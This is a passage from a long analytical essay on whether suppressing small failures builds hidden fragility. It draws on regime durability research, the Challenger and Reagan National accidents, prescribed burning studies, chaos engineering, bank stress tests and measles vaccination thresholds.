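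Later events weakened the comparison further. *Nassim "Black Swan" Taleb* (2011) reports Taleb as saying that countries with recurring political crises, such as Lebanon and Italy, were safer for investors than Saudi Arabia. Lebanon defaulted on its foreign bonds in 2020. Its currency, which the central bank had held at about 1,507 pounds to the dollar since 1997, lost more than 98% of its value. Banks had attracted dollars with high interest rates to support the peg, and many depositors could not get their money back. The collapse fits the warnings about debt and suppressed prices, but it is evidence against treating political turmoil as a sign of safety.

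Taleb's claim that Saudi Arabia is fragile is harder to judge. *Saudi Arabia crackdown and persistence of the unforeseen* (Authers, 2017) reported that he was still calling it the world's most fragile nation in 2017. The same family still ruled in 2025, but this is only weak evidence against him, because even if the monarchy had a 3% chance of falling each year, it would still have had about a 65% chance of lasting from 2011 to 2025.

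### How long authoritarian governments last

A fairer test compares many countries, as Barbara Geddes did in 1999 for authoritarian governments since 1946. She found that military governments lasted about 9 years on average, governments built around one person about 15, and single-party governments about 23. Single-party governments lasted longest even though they allow little political change, which Taleb and Treverton treat as a weakness.

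Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way found in 2022 that governments created by violent revolutions, such as those of the Soviet Union, China and Cuba, lasted much longer than other authoritarian governments. They argue that early wars destroyed rival centres of power and left a united party and a loyal army. This supports the idea that surviving a shock can strengthen a state, but these governments then suppressed opposition for decades. The Soviet state lasted about 70 years, and North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

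Insiders also remove more dictators than popular revolts do. Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth. Kuran's model therefore explains a small share of these falls, although the logic of waiting for others to move first could apply to generals planning a coup.

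Governments between full democracy and full dictatorship seem to be the most at risk of political crisis. Jack Goldstone and colleagues (2010) matched countries where civil war or another political crisis had broken out since 1955 with countries in the same region that stayed stable that year. Full democracies and full dictatorships were both much safer than partial democracies with bitterly divided factions. A model based on type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and discrimination by the state distinguished the two groups with over 80% accuracy two years ahead. James Vreeland had objected in 2008 that the usual scale of democracy partly reflects political violence, which would make intermediate governments look more prone to crisis than they are.

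These studies mostly measure how often governments fall, so the claim that suppression makes the eventual collapse worse needs separate evidence. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found in 2014 that governments built around one person were more likely than other dictatorships to end violently. Syria fits that pattern, since Assad stayed in power until December 2024, with help from Russia and Iran, through a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

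### Cases chosen after the collapse

Syria became an example because it had already collapsed, and choosing cases this way can mislead. Suppose that 5 of 100 calm, repressive governments fall within ten years, along with 10 of 50 turbulent, more open ones. Someone who studies only the five surprising collapses will find calm before every one of them, even though the turbulent governments fell four times as often.

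Some repressive governments survived the Arab uprisings. Rulers fell in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen, but none of the eight Arab monarchies did, though Bahrain's relied on troops from its neighbours. Open politics did not always protect a state, either. Germany's Weimar Republic had about twenty cabinets in fourteen years before Hitler took power. Mali had held multiparty elections for two decades when soldiers seized power in 2012.

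In IPI Global Observatory's *Risk and Robustness* (2014), Taleb responds to demands for better predictions by recommending that people strengthen a weak bridge rather than try to guess which truck will bring it down. He and Treverton conceded that their five signs cannot establish with confidence that a country is stable, only that it deserves concern. Critics replied that dozens of countries deserve concern and that governments need to know which to deal with first. An engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear, but the five signs have no agreed scale, so two analysts could apply them to the same country and disagree.

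Taleb has also been inconsistent about how much turmoil is healthy. In the 2014 interview he rejected the idea that volatility becomes dangerous above some level and cited forest fires, which he called fairly harmless when people leave them alone. That is roughly true of the old surface fires in dry pine forests, but not of fires in chaparral or on the Yellowstone plateau. A few months later he and Treverton recommended only moderate political change, more like a shift between Britain's two main parties than one between Jacobins and royalists in revolutionary France.

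## Safe organizations and the loss of warning signs

A ruler who punishes dissent learns little about how many people oppose the government. An organization that rarely has accidents can learn just as little about its own risks, even if nobody is hiding anything.

Suppose a machine has the same unknown chance p of failing each time someone uses it. The chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could plausibly be after a perfect record, statisticians look for the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

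(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a system has been used n times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 uses without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 uses without a failure.

### The space shuttle's seals

By January 1986 the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which implied an upper bound of about 12% on the risk of losing one on any flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the accident that followed, found that NASA managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers' estimates were nearer 1 in 100. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the flight record was little help in choosing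 between the two estimates. A single loss was much stronger evidence, because it was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure.

On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Gas had already damaged O-rings in these joints on 7 of the 23 earlier flights from which NASA recovered the boosters. All four flights launched below 65°F (18°C) had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 launched in warmer weather. Engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold, but they had looked mainly at the flights with damage, which hid the link between damage and temperature. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected.

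The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in a 1996 book and called the process the normalization of deviance. The original design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When engineers found some, they tested the rings and concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal. They then accepted damage within that limit as normal, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, so stricter obedience would not have prevented the accident.

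William Starbuck and Frances Milliken described a similar process in 1988 as "fine-tuning the odds until something breaks". Success makes people more confident that the next attempt will succeed, so they keep trimming safety margins that seem wasteful until they cut too much and something fails.

### Drift toward a safety boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) explained how an organization can become less safe without anyone deciding to take more risk. People have some freedom in how they do a job, within three limits: the company fails if the work costs too much, people cannot keep it up if it takes too much effort, and an accident may happen if they cut too many corners. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, so both tend to move the work toward the safety limit. A safety campaign pushes the other way only while it lasts.

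Workers would notice cost or effort rising long before it reached a limit, but they may not notice that they are close to an accident. Hazardous plants and vehicles usually have several barriers against accidents, so nothing visible happens when one fails. Suppose an accident requires three independent barriers to fail, and each fails once in 100 operations. The accident rate is then 1 in a million operations. If one barrier stops working, the rate rises to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of completing the next 1,000 operations without an accident is still about 90%.

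Rasmussen applied this account to the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people. Different departments and companies had made separate decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable, and about the harbour. Each had tried to save money or time, and none could easily see how its choices combined with the others'.

Rasmussen thought a wider safety margin might not help, because people will adapt to it and use it up. He recommended showing people where the limit is and letting them learn to work near it. Managers also need accurate information about how close they are to the limit, since "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

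The safety researcher Sidney Dekker later developed these ideas into the theory of drift into failure, in which an organization moves gradually toward an accident through small steps that each look acceptable. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000, killing 88 people, after a screw mechanism in its tail failed. When the aircraft type entered service in the 1960s, mechanics were supposed to grease the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1996 the airline had extended the interval in several steps to about 2,550 hours. Each new interval was modestly longer than the last, and none of the extensions had an immediate effect.

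### Small losses and very safe systems

If success makes people careless, a few small failures might keep them alert. In 1992, Sim Sitkin argued for a "strategy of small losses" because modest failures attract attention without being so painful that people deny them or look for someone to blame. Such failures are most useful when they result from a well-planned attempt with an uncertain outcome, and when people can respond quickly in a field they already understand. Some organizations deliberately cause harmless failures as drills.

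In 2001, René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, described a harder problem in systems such as airlines and nuclear power, which have less than about one disaster per million operations. Their accidents tend to come from unusual combinations of ordinary events, none of which looks serious alone, so reports of individual faults are a poor guide to the next disaster. Amalberti also warned that trying to remove every remaining error could backfire, partly because operators lose skill when they have little to correct. He thought the safety of such systems levels off at roughly one disaster per two million operations.

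### What rocket launches teach

*Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) tested whether organizations learn more from failure than from success by studying those that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. Launches suited the study because a failed one is hard to conceal. Madsen and Desai compared how each organization's past successes and past failures affected its later launches. Organizations learned more from failures, and how much they learned also depended on their earlier experience and the size of the failure. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that organizations that failed spectacularly often did better in the long run.

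The lessons of failure also lasted longer, though not necessarily permanently. In October 2002, a piece of foam broke off the shuttle Atlantis during launch and hit one of its boosters. The mission succeeded and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam hit the wing of Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts, 17 years after seven others died on Challenger.

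If organizations learn more from large failures, Sitkin's small losses have the drawback that they may teach less. Morgan reports in *Learning From Failed Attempts* that Madsen nevertheless suggests learning from smaller, less costly mistakes. An organization may also not survive a large failure, which would leave it no later launches to improve.

Counting past failures can also make an organization seem to have learned when it hasn't. Suppose an organization fails in exactly two of its ten launches, at random. Once both failures have happened, every remaining launch is a success, so a researcher who looks only within that record may conclude that the failures taught the organization something. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* also notes that most results from historical records favour learning from failure, whereas fieldwork inside organizations suggests that any such learning is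 surprising. The launch study is therefore reasonable evidence that failures can be informative, but it doesn't show that having more of them makes an organization safer overall.

### Why airlines kept getting safer

Airlines are a better test of whether organizations need accidents to stay careful. Flying kept getting safer after crashes became rare, which suggests that they don't. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death per flight, worldwide, fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Risk continued to fall long after Amalberti expected it to level off. In the United States, scheduled passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without an accident that killed more than one person.

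Airlines found ways to learn about danger without waiting for crashes. The need for them became clear in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry, through which pilots, controllers and others can describe near misses. Because NASA is not the aviation regulator and removes names from the reports, people have less reason to fear punishment.

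Many airlines also analyse data from the recorders on routine flights. The data can show that a landing was too fast or a descent too steep, even if the crew did not notice or report it. Trained observers sometimes ride in the cockpit to see how crews handle ordinary problems. An accident investigation usually concerns one flight, while these methods provide information from thousands of flights that end safely.

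Over the same decades, engines became more reliable and aircraft gained systems that warn pilots about nearby mountains and other aircraft, so we cannot tell from the fall in deaths how much reporting contributed. Still, the fall shows that an industry can prevent most of its accidents for decades without the remaining risk growing.

An airport, runway or route can be dangerous even when the average risk of flying is low. Ten million flights without a crash put the upper bound on the average risk at 3 in 10 million per flight, but nearly all of those flights may have used other airports, runways or routes.

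### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was approaching Reagan National Airport, beside the Potomac River near Washington, while an Army helicopter flew south along the river. The controller had asked the jet to switch to runway 33, which took it across the helicopter's path. The helicopter crew twice reported that they could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it by eye, which is called visual separation. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), concludes that the crew had not positively identified the jet. When the controller told them to pass behind it, a brief press of a radio switch in the helicopter blocked the instruction. The aircraft collided about 278 feet above the river, killing all 67 people on board. It was the country's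 deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

The helicopter was above the 200-foot limit for its route, but even at 200 feet over the river's east bank, a helicopter would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. Farther from the bank, the gap was smaller. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had placed the route there without procedures to keep the two kinds of traffic apart.

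The NTSB found many close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport in records from before the accident:

| Source | Period | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
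| Mandatory reports by controllers | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |

The two figures of 85 come from separate records and match by coincidence. The radar figures cover 39 months without a collision. By the 3/n rule, those months alone could not rule out a rate of almost one collision a year. The close encounters were much more informative than the lack of accidents, although in some, the pilots could see each other and were keeping clear as intended.

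After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving the helicopter route away from the approach to runway 33. Members later recalled getting little response, and one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for security or continuity of government. In 2022 the group proposed marking three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA declined because its charting rules reserved that term for places on the ground. It also could not produce records of the yearly route reviews its rules required.

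FAA software that automatically flagged risky encounters produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the encounters as a near collision. Cockpit collision-avoidance systems had issued fewer instructions to climb or descend per flight near Reagan National than the national average. This was also falsely reassuring, because the systems do not issue those instructions close to the ground and so could not register the encounters nearest the runway.

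The Army knew even less. Its records of near misses over the previous five years included none near the airport, and it had not funded a programme to analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety. Helicopter crews often did not know they had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit.

Controllers' careful work had also hidden the problem from some Army pilots. One had flown the route about 200 times and met traffic for runway 33 fewer than ten times. Each time, the controller had told him to wait until the jet had passed, and it had "never even crossed his mind" that he and a jet might collide. These instructions were a blocking measure because they prevented collisions without moving the route. Airline traffic at the airport grew from about 175,000 takeoffs and landings in 1991 to 294,000 in 2024.

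The NTSB describes the growing reliance on visual separation as a normalization of deviance, citing Vaughan and Rasmussen. Controllers routinely approved visual separation because it kept traffic moving, and some helicopter pilots had begun requesting it before they saw the other aircraft. One Army instructor admitted doing this when he knew the traffic was still far off.

The FAA removed the section of the route beside the airport from its charts about six weeks after the collision. Near misses had not led to that change in the twelve years since 2013, which fits Madsen and Desai's finding that the size of a failure affects how well organizations learn from it. Near-miss reports can replace accidents as a source of information, but they put less pressure on officials to act.

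More alarms would not necessarily have helped. The control tower's conflict alert sounded during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. The NTSB cites earlier research estimating that 81 to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. People who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly to a real one. The NTSB recommended alerts that indicate how serious a conflict is, and a public database of close encounters based on a single definition.

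### Drift in hindsight

After an accident, investigators can always find earlier shortcuts that seem to have led to it. They seldom study organizations that took similar shortcuts and had no accident. Airlines often lengthen maintenance intervals after years of good results, and many of these changes are safe and free up money to address other hazards. An outsider in 1996 would have had trouble telling Alaska Airlines' decision from a sensible one. Rasmussen's model has the same weakness, since it does not specify how to locate the safety limit before somebody crosses it.

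The case for drift is stronger when someone identified the danger beforehand, as the controllers at Reagan National did. But they marked three hotspots, and the collision occurred at only one. Even a good warning usually shows only where an accident might happen, not when or whether it will.

Watching the wrong small failures can also mislead organizations. In 1931 the American insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many companies concluded that if they prevented minor injuries, they would prevent disasters too. This works only if minor injuries and disasters have the same causes. Handrails and gloves reduce falls and cuts, but they don't prevent chemical leaks.

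BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had the lowest injury rate in its history in 2004, although three workers died there that year. In March 2005, operators restarting a unit pumped too much flammable liquid into a tower. The liquid overflowed through an old vent into the open air and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that pressures or liquid levels had been abnormally high in most of the tower's 17 start-ups in the previous five years. The refinery had not investigated those start-ups as near misses, though they were a much better guide to the risk of an explosion than its injury rate.

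## Deliberately allowing or causing small failures

Foresters, software engineers and bank supervisors all stage small or imaginary failures, but with different results. A prescribed burn removes fuel. In chaos engineering, engineers break part of a running computer system to find faults and practise repairs. A bank stress test only calculates what a bank would lose in a severe recession. It can reveal a weakness, but the weakness remains unless the bank has to raise capital or take less risk.

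### What prescribed burning achieves

*Tamm review* (Davis, Peeler and colleagues, 2024) combined 40 studies of conifer forests in the western United States where a wildfire had burned both treated and untreated land. The studies measured fire severity in several ways, such as the share of trees killed or the height of scorch marks. The table gives the average results for dry pine and mixed-conifer forests.

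| Treatment before the wildfire | Reduction in severity |
|---|---|
| Thinning, then a prescribed burn | 72% |
| Thinning, with cut branches burned in piles or removed | 62% |
| Prescribed burn alone | 62% |
| Thinning alone | 27%, not clearly different from zero |

Thinning alone means cutting small trees and leaving the cut branches on the ground. In 40% of the observations of thinning alone, the treated forest burned more severely than the untreated forest. Treatments worked about as well in hot or windy weather, when the most damaging fires tend to burn, as in milder conditions. Wildfires were 66% less severe on land treated within the previous ten years, but only 28% less severe where the treatment was older.

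These figures describe severity inside the treated areas, not whether the treatments made fires smaller. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that foresters may burn without thinning mainly where the forest is already fairly open. Part of the 62% may therefore reflect that openness rather than the burning.

The effect was much smaller in the extreme fire season of 2020. *Effect of Recent Prescribed Burning and Land Management on Wildfire Burn Severity* (Kelp, Burke and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 patches treated in the previous two years with a ring of untreated land around each. Satellite images showed that severity was on average 16% lower inside the patches. The 115 treatments that used fire reduced severity by 27%, while thinning by machine had no clear effect.

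The records also gave only a point and an area for each treatment, so the researchers drew a circle around each point, which probably included some untreated land. They had the true outlines for a smaller set of Californian treatments, where the estimated reduction was 29% using circles and 36% using the outlines. Treatments near homes had no significant effect. Crews mostly thin there instead of burning, but even the burns made no clear difference.

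Prescribed burns also produce smoke, about 17% as much per hectare as a wildfire. Kelp and colleagues estimated that burning first reduced the smoke from a later wildfire on the same land by 34%, although this estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. At those rates, prescribed burning reduces total smoke only if more than half of the treated land later burns in a wildfire. The researchers put that share at 75% within eight years and calculated a net reduction in smoke of 14%.

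The 75% figure may be too high, because the researchers counted a burn as having met a wildfire if one came within 5 kilometres of it. They note that the figure agrees with another estimate for northern California. The evidence that burning reduces wildfire severity is stronger than the evidence that it reduces total smoke.

Xiao Wu and colleagues (2023) used 20 years of satellite records from about 124,000 square kilometres of Californian forest to study mild fires of any origin. They compared each area that burned at low intensity with a weighted mix of similar unburned areas. In conifer forests, a recent mild fire reduced the risk of a high-intensity one by 64%, with an uncertainty range of 41 to 78%. The protection lasted at least six years, though Stanford University (2023) reports that it weakened over that time and was smaller in oak forests.

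Kelp and colleagues caution that such fires are an imperfect substitute for prescribed burns, because lightning starts many of them and they occur in different seasons and places. Wu's results are therefore more directly useful for deciding whether to let a mild wildfire burn than for planning prescribed burns.

### Burns that escape and burns that never happen

The US Forest Service lights about 4,500 prescribed fires in an average year, and about seven escape, according to GAO's *Fully Following Leading Practices for Agency Reforms Would Strengthen Prescribed Fire Program* (2024), an audit for Congress. Two escaped fires caused the largest wildfire in New Mexico's history.

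In January 2022, crews in the Santa Fe National Forest burned piles of wood while snow lay on the ground. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022* (2022) reports that the burn smouldered underground for months and became the Calf Canyon fire in April. On 6 April, another crew in the same district lit the Las Dispensas burn and lost control of it within hours. It became the Hermit's Peak fire, which merged with the Calf Canyon fire. Together they burned more than 137,000 hectares and destroyed at least 160 homes.

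The Las Dispensas crew had followed an approved plan. But the U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022) found that the forest was much drier than the crew realized, and that earlier thinning had left fine fuel on the ground. Managers wanted to catch up after two years of delays, and there were few days when both the crew and the weather were suitable. The burn was part of a plan to protect the water supply of Las Vegas, New Mexico. Ash and sediment from a severe fire nearby had polluted that supply in 2000.

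A few escaped burns can cause most of the damage, so a low escape rate is a poor guide to the cost of escapes. Congress has set aside over $5 billion to compensate people harmed by the New Mexico fire. The Forest Service had been burning an average of about 570,000 hectares a year. If an escape this costly happened once a decade, it would add nearly $900 to the average cost of burning a hectare, but one such fire is not enough to estimate how often they happen.

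After the New Mexico fire, the Forest Service stopped prescribed burning nationwide for 90 days. A longer decline came in 2025, when the area treated with prescribed burns fell to about 360,000 hectares, from about 650,000 in both 2023 and 2024, according to NPR's *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead* (2026). The agency said its staff had been busy fighting wildfires and conditions in the Southeast were unsuitable, partly because Hurricane Helene had left so much fuel. But prescribed burning also fell in several states the hurricane had not affected, according to the agency's own data. The agency had lost 16% of its workforce by that summer.

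In April 2026, along with the return to full suppression, the Interior Department began requiring explicit approval for prescribed fires on its land after a certain point in the wildfire season. NPR's *New burn bans and Trump's battle with immigration and DEI* (2026) predicted that the Forest Service's total for 2026 would also be low, but an agency tracker already showed about 400,000 hectares, more than in all of 2025. The two totals may not cover the same months, because the agency's year begins in October.

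The Teakettle Experimental Forest in California had not had a major wildfire since 1865. The ecologist Matthew Hurteau and his colleagues began planning a prescribed burn there in 2020 and obtained more than $5 million for it. In August 2025, while they were still waiting for the Forest Service to finish its environmental reviews, a wildfire burned the whole forest in a day and killed many of the old trees. The results of Davis and colleagues suggest that the planned burn would have saved some of those trees.

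Even in better years, federal agencies have treated land slowly compared with how quickly the benefit fades. Breakthrough Journal's *Trump's Reorganization Adds to Perfect Storm of Wildfire Risk* (2026) reports that they have recently treated 2 to 2.8 million hectares a year, while 47 million are at high or very high risk. At that rate, treating all 47 million once would take about 17 to 23 years, even if they treated nothing else.

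### Breaking software on purpose

Netflix popularized chaos engineering with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Ali Basiri and colleagues at Netflix set out the principles of chaos engineering in a 2016 article.

Suppose a video service has a program that recommends films. The engineers believe that if it fails, customers will see a standard list instead and keep watching. They could test this in four steps:

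1. They define normal behaviour by choosing a measure of whether customers are getting what they want. Netflix uses the number of times per second that customers start a video, which follows a predictable daily pattern.
2. They form a hypothesis, here that customers will start just as many videos without the recommendations.
3. They inject the fault in a limited area. For example, they make the recommendations fail for 1% of customers and choose another 1% for comparison.
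4. They compare the two groups and stop at once if the affected customers start fewer videos. If there is no difference, they can try a larger group.

If 100,000 customers an hour try to start a video, a fault that blocks everyone for five minutes affects about 8,300 of them, while the same fault in the experiment affects about 83.

Deliberate faults need to resemble the failures a system is likely to face. On Christmas Eve 2012, Amazon accidentally deleted data from the equipment that distributes traffic among the servers it rents out, and many Netflix customers lost service for hours. Chaos Monkey had been shutting down individual servers for more than a year, but this had not prepared Netflix for the failure. Netflix later began to rehearse the loss of an entire region of Amazon's data centres by moving customers to another region. When one of those regions had serious trouble in September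 2015, Netflix's service was disrupted only briefly, and the company credited the rehearsals.

Google has run company-wide disaster tests since 2006. They cover people as well as machines, for instance by simulating an earthquake that cuts off the company's Californian headquarters. Kripa Krishnan, who led the programme, reported in 2012 that during one test, staff at a data centre running on generators did not know how to get emergency spending approved for more fuel.

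Google also causes failures to keep its engineers from relying too much on one system. Many of its programs use a service called Chubby to coordinate their work. Chubby failed so rarely that teams built programs that could not run without it, much as people build houses behind a levee that has never failed. Google therefore set a target for Chubby's reliability. If no real failure has brought it down to the target in a given quarter, engineers shut it down briefly. Teams that depend on it too heavily find out and have to add an alternative. The planned shutdown is a draining measure if the teams make these repairs.

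Evidence of the benefits comes mainly from practitioners. Netflix reported in 2016 that about 200 automated experiments on the start-up of its app had found five potential failures that customers would notice, one of which required a combination of faults. This count does not measure how many outages the experiments prevented. In a 2021 survey by Gremlin, a company that sells chaos engineering tools, teams that frequently ran experiments tended to report more reliable services, but well-run teams may be more likely both to run frequent experiments and to have reliable services.

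Independent research shows that badly handled small faults cause large failures. In 2014 Ding Yuan and colleagues examined 198 failures in five widely used data systems, 48 of them catastrophic. In 92% of the catastrophic cases, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. The researchers concluded that simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the underlying fault in 58% of the catastrophic cases. Engineers can run such tests before release, which lets them find many faults without breaking a live service.

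### Stress tests for banks

In a stress test, supervisors estimate how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession. Suppose a bank has capital of 8 for every 100 of assets and would lose 5, leaving it with 3. If supervisors want it to have at least 4.5 after the recession, it needs another 1.5 now. The test makes the bank safer only if the bank then raises that capital.

The US test of 2009 included this second step. Investors did not know which banks could survive the financial crisis, so supervisors estimated what the 19 largest would lose if the recession deepened. In May they reported that the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in that case, and that ten of them needed a total of $75 billion in extra capital. Those ten had six months to raise it, and the Treasury promised to supply whatever private investors would not. Only one, the car lender GMAC, needed the Treasury's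 money. Without that promise, announcing which banks were short of capital might have started a run on them.

The test also gave investors new information. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino found in 2010 that investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. Share prices fell at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected.

Stress tests then became a regular requirement. Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman reported in 2018 that tested banks reduced lending, especially to riskier borrowers. Kristle Cortés and colleagues found in 2020 that the banks most affected by the tests moved small-business lending away from riskier places, but total lending did not fall because smaller banks filled the gap. The tests therefore seem to have made large banks safer partly by moving risk to other lenders.

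A mild stress test can be falsely reassuring. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. The test did not assume that any European government would default, although fear of such defaults was driving the crisis.

The American tests missed the danger from rising interest rates in 2023 for a similar reason. Their main scenarios were deep recessions in which interest rates fell close to zero, which would have raised the value of the bonds whose losses ruined Silicon Valley Bank. Congress and regulators had also loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018 and 2019, so the bank was not due to take its first test until 2024.

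Silicon Valley Bank's own calculations showed a growing risk from interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, the bank responded in 2022 by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money there. This reduced the measured risk without changing the bonds or the deposits.

The Federal Reserve is now changing the tests. Large banks must hold a buffer of capital based partly on their results. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging the results over two years so that the buffer would vary less. In October 2025 it proposed publishing its models and asking for comments on them and on each year's scenarios. Banks had complained that they could not plan around secret models, and outsiders are more likely to find errors in models they can examine. In February 2026 the Fed decided to leave the buffers unchanged until 2027 while it considered the comments.

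Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that banks could adjust their holdings to suit a published test without becoming safer. He pointed to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guaranteed much of America's mortgage debt. Their regulator had published its stress test in full. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in 2015 that the regulator never updated the model's estimates with new data and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. Publishing the test may have done less harm than failing to update it, and the Federal Reserve could avoid that failure by changing its models and scenarios regularly.

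### When a small failure is worth causing

A deliberate failure is most useful when it resembles the large one people fear. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from each other and the internet for about six hours. The company had often rehearsed losing a data centre or a whole region, but never the network connecting them. Its engineers said the rehearsals still helped them restore services without overloading the system. Prescribed burns have a similar limit. They imitate the surface fires of dry conifer forests, but in the shrublands that Kelp and colleagues studied, treatments did not reduce severity.

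People who deliberately cause a small failure must also be able to stop it. In April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine tested whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. They had disabled some safety systems and were running the reactor at low power, where it was unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the design of the control rods briefly increased the reaction, and the reactor exploded. Nobody had told the operators that pressing the button could increase the reaction.

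Any estimate of the harm from these tests has to include the risk that one gets out of control. Suppose a large failure does 1,000 units of harm and has a 5% chance of happening each year. Monthly tests that each do 1 unit of harm do 12 units a year, so they are worthwhile if they reduce the yearly chance of a large failure to below 3.8%. If each test also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the large failure, the expected harm from testing doubles to 24 units a year, and the tests must bring the chance of a large failure from other causes below 2.6%. How often to test therefore depends on the harm done by both the tests and the large failures, as did the best rate of cascades in the sandpile of Noël and colleagues.

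## Cases where suppression works

With enough coverage, measles vaccination prevents large outbreaks as well as small ones. The accumulated fragility is the number of people who can still catch measles. An outbreak reduces that number by making people ill, whereas a vaccine reduces it without the illness. Vaccination is therefore a draining measure. Unlike foresters, who sometimes light small fires to prevent large ones, health services don't have to start small outbreaks.

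### How much vaccination is enough

The necessary coverage depends on R, the number of people one case infects in a population where everyone is susceptible. If only a share s of the population is susceptible, one case infects about R × s people. An outbreak dies out when that number is below 1, so s must be below 1/R and the immune share must be above

1 − 1/R.

If R is 15, a typical value for measles, the threshold is 93%. Corey and Noymer (2016), in *A 'post-honeymoon' measles epidemic in Burundi*, obtained a range of 6.7 to 20 for R, which puts the threshold between 85% and 95%. Because vaccines sometimes fail, a programme has to vaccinate a larger share of people than the threshold. If 95% of children are vaccinated and the vaccine works in 95% of those, only about 90% of all children become immune. The World Health Organization recommends at least 95% coverage with two doses (Auzenbergs,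 Fu and colleagues, 2023, *Health effects of routine measles vaccination and supplementary immunisation activities*). The second dose protects most of the children in whom the first one failed.

Smallpox spread less easily than measles. Estimates of its R are often between about 3.5 and 6, which puts the herd immunity threshold at roughly 71 to 83%. Health workers also traced cases and vaccinated the people around them, which stopped outbreaks even where overall coverage was low. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Countries then stopped routine vaccination, so most people alive today could catch smallpox. This vulnerability has grown for decades without causing an epidemic because the virus no longer circulates. The only known stocks are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

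### Honeymoon epidemics

Vaccination below the threshold slows the growth in the number of susceptible people but does not stop it. McLean and Anderson (1988) simulated this in *Measles in developing countries. Part II. The predicted impact of mass vaccination*, using infection data from Dakar, Senegal. In the simulation, measles became very rare for several years after vaccination began and then returned in epidemics. They named the quiet phase the honeymoon period.

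In a hypothetical town of 60,000 people, 1,000 babies are born each year and everyone lives to 60. If one person with measles would infect 15 others when everyone is susceptible (R = 15), the disease can spread once 4,000 people are susceptible. A mass vaccination campaign leaves 1,000 children susceptible, and the town then immunizes a fixed share of newborns.

| Newborns immunized | New susceptible people each year | Years until measles can spread |
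|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3 |
| 50% | 500 | 6 |
| 80% | 200 | 15 |
| 95% | 50 | Never |

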